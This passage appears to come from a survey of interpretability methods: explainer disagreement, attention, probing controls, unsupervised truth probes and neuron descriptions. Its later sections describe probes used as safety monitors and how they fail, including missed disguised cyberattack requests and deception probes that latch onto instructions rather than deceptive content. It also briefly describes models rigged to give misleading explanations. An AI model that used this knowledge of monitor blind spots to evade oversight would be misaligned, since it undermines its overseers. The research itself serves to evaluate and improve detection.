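The attack on LIME and SHAP proves that a model can behave one way on real data while its explanation suggests another, but it does not show how often this happens when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) addressed both questions for feature visualisation. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Researchers take the resulting image to show what the unit detects.

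To make a network's visualisations misleading, Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images of the visualisation process with 99.49% accuracy. They used it to switch units between one signal for photographs and another for synthetic images. One unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make units' visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. Altering the whole last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique, which needed no added classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network almost identical, with no loss of accuracy.

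They then examined an ordinary network. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

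There is a similar reason to worry about using LIME and SHAP on ordinary models. Training shapes how a model behaves on data like its training data, but leaves its behaviour on unusual combinations of feature values largely to chance. An explainer that relies on such combinations may therefore report something irrelevant even if nobody designed the model to mislead. Random sampling adds to the problem, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The rigged classifier is still not typical, because its builders had to train a detector to separate real inputs from artificial ones so cleanly, and an ordinary model has no such detector.

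### When explainers disagree

Comparing explainers on ordinary models gives a rough idea of how serious the problem is, because when two explainers give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw scores, since each method has its own scale. They cared instead about the top features, their order and their signs.

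Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures. Four compare the top *k* features of two explanations. They measure the share of features in common and the share that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The other two compare whole rankings, one by rank correlation and the other by the fraction of feature pairs placed in the same order. The researchers used these measures to compare six explanation methods on models of tabular data, news text and photographs.

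On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Agreement looked better when measured by the share of top features in common, but this is a weak test on this dataset because two random lists of five features out of seven would overlap by 71% on average. On news text, most pairs agreed on the word at a given rank less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

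Some of this disagreement would occur even if every method worked perfectly. For a linear model, the gradient for feature *i* is $w_i$, gradient times input is $w_i x_i$, and SHAP with independent features gives $w_i(x_i - \text{mean}_i)$. If a higher income helps a loan application and the applicant earns less than average, the gradient for income is positive because more income would help, while the SHAP score is negative because this applicant's income hurts compared with an average one. The COMPAS results partly fit this account. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other.

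Practitioners rarely resolved disagreements between explanations by measuring which was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition selects for plausibility, and would favour the explanation that makes a biased model look sensible. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. The remaining two of the 14 suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

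*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them. This would reduce confusion for users, but explainers can agree and still be wrong. LIME and SHAP, for example, might agree on a wrong explanation of a classifier designed to fool both. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that explanations can also differ between classifiers that perform similarly but use different measures of distance between data points, and it recommends reporting which measure was used.

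### Attention as explanation

Attention seemed to offer an explanation from inside the model. In the text classifiers at the centre of the dispute, a recurrent network processes the words in order and produces a list of activations $h_i$ at each position. An attention layer assigns each position a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and the classifier computes its output from $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. Many researchers read $\alpha_i$ as the importance of word *i*.

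Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. When they shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or replaced them with very different ones found by search, its predictions often barely changed. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the original set cannot be a faithful explanation of it.

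In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first finding but rejected the argument based on the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

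They also tested classifiers with every word given equal attention weight. F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news. The news model hardly needed attention, so shuffling its attention weights reveals little about attention in general.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained complete rival models to make similar predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than the hand-made ones had. To test whether the rival weights were equally informative, they gave each set to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905 and the rival weights 0.700. On anaemia records, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932. Attention was therefore far from arbitrary on most of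 the four tasks, but on the anaemia task a very different set of weights worked just as well.

Even a useful attention weight may not measure a word's importance. Madsen and colleagues explain that a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each $h_i$, so a high weight at "film" may reflect the "terrible" before it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes two other studies. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words and found that attention combined with its gradient predicted the words' importance better than attention alone. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) studied whether attention gives plausible explanations, which can be plausible without being faithful. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the critique also prompted new attention mechanisms and training methods, while other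 researchers questioned the need for faithful attention when saliency methods already existed.

Researchers still use attention as an explanation, sometimes with a check that answers part of the criticism. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and uses attention to pick out the relevant sentences. The paper cites both sides of the dispute and reports how the predictions change when the sentences with the highest attention weights are deleted.

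## Control tasks and distractors: what a probe's accuracy shows

To build a probe for parts of speech, researchers run sentences through a trained network, leave its weights alone, and record the list of activations $h_i$ at each word. They then fit a classifier that predicts the word's label from $h_i$. The simplest version is linear:

$$P(\text{label} \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then measure accuracy on new sentences.

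"Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so a probe that labels both uses correctly must get information about the context from the activations. Nobody had given the network grammatical labels, so probe accuracies of around 97% looked like evidence that it had learned grammar by itself.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the grammar from its own training labels. To find out how much a probe can learn on its own, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from the network's activations and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy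 on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe could memorise arbitrary labels for most words. It may have memorised the real labels too, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better on random answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

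A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. A probe on an untrained network reached 96.3%, so from accuracy alone it would seem that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

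Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the goal as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about the labels *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

*H* measures uncertainty, and $H_q$ is the average prediction loss of a probe *q*. Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, because learning a language involves memorising a lot about individual words.

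Pimentel and colleagues' own argument implies that mutual information cannot be used to determine what a network has learned. If different sentences always produce different activations, a perfect probe could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, however good or bad the network is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not define how to measure this.

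Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with ever larger batches. The total length is:

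$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

Here *x* stands for the activations, *y* for the labels, *K* for the number of possible labels, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The message is short if a probe can learn the labels from few examples. For ELMo's first layer, a large probe's accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the message took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's input layer, which has no information about context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still took the shorter message (173 kilobits against 302).

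*Pareto Probing* (2020) treats the problem as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the control itself. Its probe seemed especially unlikely to learn a task by itself, yet scored 74.48% on random labels, so the paper argues that success on random labels may not always come from the probe alone.

Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above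 a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the activations contain a property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense on separate sentences. In one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after training on an equally large set with mixed tenses. Across four network designs and three grammatical properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than three percentage points between the two kinds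 of training.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks took as input. When Ravichander and colleagues started one of the networks with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. They also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, where it did not affect the answer, and a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information.

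To test whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it. Suppose a linear probe reads a property along a direction *w*. The following projection deletes that direction from an activation vector *h*:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Deleting the direction *w* = (1, 0) from *h* = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Another direction may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe, deleted the directions it found, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

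They applied the method to BERT's word predictions, which were about 94% accurate before any deletion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer later repeated part of the experiment with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). One of these methods, mean projection, deletes one direction per label, based on that label's average activations. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each deletion.

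| Property deleted | Original method | Its random control | Mean projection | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Starts of phrases | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |

A probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance, though six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

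The result for phrases also depends on the set-up. BERT's accuracy was so high because its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word from context.

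The original method was also too destructive. For grammatical relations, it deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions also ruined BERT's predictions. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' rerun, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties. With mean projection, targeted deletions did more damage than random ones for all three. This is better evidence that BERT uses grammar, but the effects were much smaller than Elazar and colleagues had reported.

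### A search for truth without labels

Probes normally need labelled examples, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model's statement is true when people cannot check it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe *p* to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

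$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ is the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes the probe for giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would fit this pattern.

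Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, most models' accuracy changed little, but one model's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. CCS therefore seemed able to recover correct answers from a model's activations even when the model's own answers were false.

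Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. Suppose a probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, where *h* is any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The first term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. Since *h* is either 0 or 1, the second term, $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, is also 0. A probe for an irrelevant property can therefore achieve zero loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent the property.

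To see what CCS training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distractors to film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's answer matched the answer in the text, without tracking her beliefs.

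They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency. This suggests that CCS found truth in the original experiments because the difference between true and false answers was already prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, and proposes a further normalisation to remove distractors. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but labelling requires someone to know the right answers.

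### Probes as detectors

Probes have since returned as practical detectors, mostly trained with labels. Developers who use a probe to flag dangerous requests need it to separate them from ordinary ones, but they do not need to show that the network uses the information or that the probe learned none of the distinction itself. A network that retains information irrelevant to its own task even gives a detector more information to use. A large probe with low selectivity is acceptable if it performs well on new requests.

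Probes also need little extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The claim is now easier to test, but probes still often fail on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new examples from the same datasets. It was 79–95% on unfamiliar harmless requests but 0–43% on harmful requests from two other datasets, so the probes mostly failed by classifying harmful requests as harmless.

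A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, usually scoring above 95%. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful, but labelled most of them correctly after the researchers paraphrased them. These probes had learned the style of the datasets, partly because each was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset.

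Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained on a broader mixture to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. One obstacle was long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores over every token (a word or part of a word), so a 50-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens barely affects the result. Kramár and colleagues instead took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

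$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token *j* and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight. The table compares this probe with simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests. The last column combines nine error rates, with most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
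|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Best ten-token average | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The new probe largely solved the problem of long prompts without training on long examples, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. It still missed over 40% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives another reason to combine a probe with a language model. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as robust as separate classifiers, and its errors overlapped less with those of the classifiers than the classifiers' errors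 overlapped with each other.

Deception is harder to detect than a harmful request, partly because researchers have to decide what counts as an example. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.948 to 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best scored only 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Nearly all did well on the new dataset in which honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions to the model. On the other, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best score was 0.706. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. The paper also cites a score of 0.964 on the harder dataset for a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on a larger model, so the failure may not be general.

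In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions for creating the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a separate probe for each.

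## New data and removal: what single neurons mean and whether they matter

Researchers who interpret single neurons don't fit a model to labels, so control tasks don't apply. They can check whether a neuron's apparent meaning holds in other texts, and whether the network does worse without it.

### Early successes

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one unit took high values in positive text and low values in negative text. A classifier using only this unit identified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value while the network generated reviews, the sentiment of the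 reviews changed to match. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how to use this method to produce fake reviews, with the unit set to +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones.

Vision researchers had found selective neurons too, and in 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted them systematically in *Network Dissection*. For each unit, they marked the image regions where it was most active and compared these with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "dog" and so on. They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions was more than 4% of the total area they covered. Many units qualified, but two regions of equal size pass if they share only 8% of their area.

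### The same neuron in different texts

The sentiment unit also worked on film reviews, but these are similar to the product reviews it was learned from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test, searching four separate collections of text for the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one collection suggested song titles. In another they suggested historical events, or perhaps just sentences that begin with a date. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

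Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrowness of common text collections. Every possible sentence can be pictured as a point on a map, with similar sentences close together, and a neuron as measuring how far east each sentence lies. Each collection covers only a patch of the map. The easternmost sentences in one patch may lie in the north, among song titles, and those in another patch in the south, among dates. Each set looks coherent because neighbouring sentences resemble each other, but the neuron measures only how far east they lie.

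They recommend that researchers use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did so, taking each neuron's top examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It also chose neurons that promote one next word, on the grounds that such a neuron should do the same job in any context. It conceded that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

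### Automated descriptions

A person can label a few hundred neurons, but in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and proposed a short description. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, a small minority of the total. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

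Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the most confident of these descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description names and on nothing else. A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, should respond to "Tuesday" in any sentence and ignore "January". Even the highest-scoring descriptions made many errors. A description can have a high correlation on top passages despite these errors, because those passages contain few of the near misses that would show it is too broad.

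Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers by patching their activations from one input into another. If the model uses these neurons to represent the described concept, its answer should change to match. The patches had little or no effect. The descriptions may have been wrong, or the model may store the same information in many other places as well. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether single neurons were the right unit to describe.

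### Selective neurons that the network can spare

Vision researchers had met the second problem years earlier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then deleted units one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy, which selectivity predicted poorly. Deleting a unit that responded mainly to one class generally reduced accuracy no more than deleting one that showed no clear difference between classes.

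Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed the result for overall accuracy but found that deleting a single unit could seriously reduce accuracy on individual classes. A unit's selectivity, along with its other properties, did predict which classes would suffer. The two findings are compatible. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, deleting a unit that matters for only one of them can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

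In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by training new ones with a loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Deleting units from a finished network cannot answer this question, because the network has already learned to rely on the units it has. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points, and pushing it almost to zero in another lowered accuracy by only about two. Rewarding selectivity quickly damaged accuracy in every network they tried. These results are strong evidence that image classifiers don't need neurons devoted to single classes. They are weaker evidence about neurons for curves or textures, which serve many classes and so score low on this measure whatever they do.

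### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, chose neurons by their effect on the output instead of by what activated them. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

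$\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation and *P* is the probability of the correct word. The integral adds up the changes in that probability as the activation rises from zero to $\bar{w}$. They kept only neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation changed it by less than 2%. Other researchers hoped to edit a model's facts by changing such neurons.

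In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) accepted that the neurons have an effect but disputed calling them "knowledge neurons". They applied the same procedure to whether a noun takes "this" or "these", which is a matter of grammar rather than a fact about the world, and found neurons with the same sort of effect. Changing the neurons also shifted the probabilities of words, but usually not which word the model ranked first. A model that has learned a fact should be able to use it in reverse and with synonyms, but edited models did this badly. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of word use, and that calling those patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

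By then most researchers had given up on reading networks neuron by neuron, and many had turned to sparse autoencoders. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained probes that could use only *k* neurons and, even with *k* = 1, found neurons closely tied to particular properties of the text. But these were a few neurons among hundreds of thousands, too few to build a method on.

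### The famous examples reread

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to move on from neurons. He had started the OpenAI project that found 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and he co-wrote the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons famous. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, re-examines two of that article's examples from InceptionV1, an early image classifier.

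The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America digest, reports that Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in neurons with spare capacity and later neurons read it back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

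Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, by his own assessment. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Instead, he saw coarser categories in smaller networks, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is good evidence that superposition doesn't cause the hard-to-interpret neurons in this family of networks. The result may not carry over to language models, which have far more concepts to store.

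For language models, he offers an audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take large negative or positive values, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are ones he and his colleagues do not yet understand. The figures are preliminary, and he warns that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single thing.

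The second condition is a serious difficulty. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by saying that neurons grow outwards during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He watched this happen, so the connection is real. But someone who looks for a connection in the finished neuron alone can usually find one, and the audit's result would then depend on the auditor's ingenuity. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much depends on the definition. It uses language models to break a neuron's triggers into separate conditions and group them by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found about five groups per neuron.

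### Tests on a current model

Four weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and runs only a few experts on each token.

They first asked how many activations matter. At every step they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and removed the rest. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. But most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a small rise in the average can hide much greater damage on the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

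Tigges and colleagues next used a method that doesn't depend on whether a neuron's triggers look alike. For each neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for far more of the effect than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

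They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways. A judge model that read a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because even a description that is too broad can score well. "Places in the American West" would wrongly predict that the Colorado neuron activates on Utah, but random passages rarely mention Utah, so the error would rarely lower the score.

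The second test was harder. They removed a neuron, had a model simulate its activations token by token from the description, and put the simulated values back. If $L$ is the model's loss, the result can be written as:

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{\text{the most damage that could be restored}} = 0.73$$

The descriptions were accurate enough to reproduce most of a neuron's function when substituted for it, at least where the neuron is strongly active. The agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

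These findings concern only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They justify this restriction by showing that strong activations carry most of the neuron's influence. Weak activations are harder to describe and less important to the model, but the method would miss a behaviour that arises from many of them at once.

### What a neuron adds

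Two groups outside Goodfire had reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents as the parts of a circuit. They used unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has", and let *m* be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated influence, kept the top few as the circuit *C*, and fixed all the others at their average values. Two quantities measure success:

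$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

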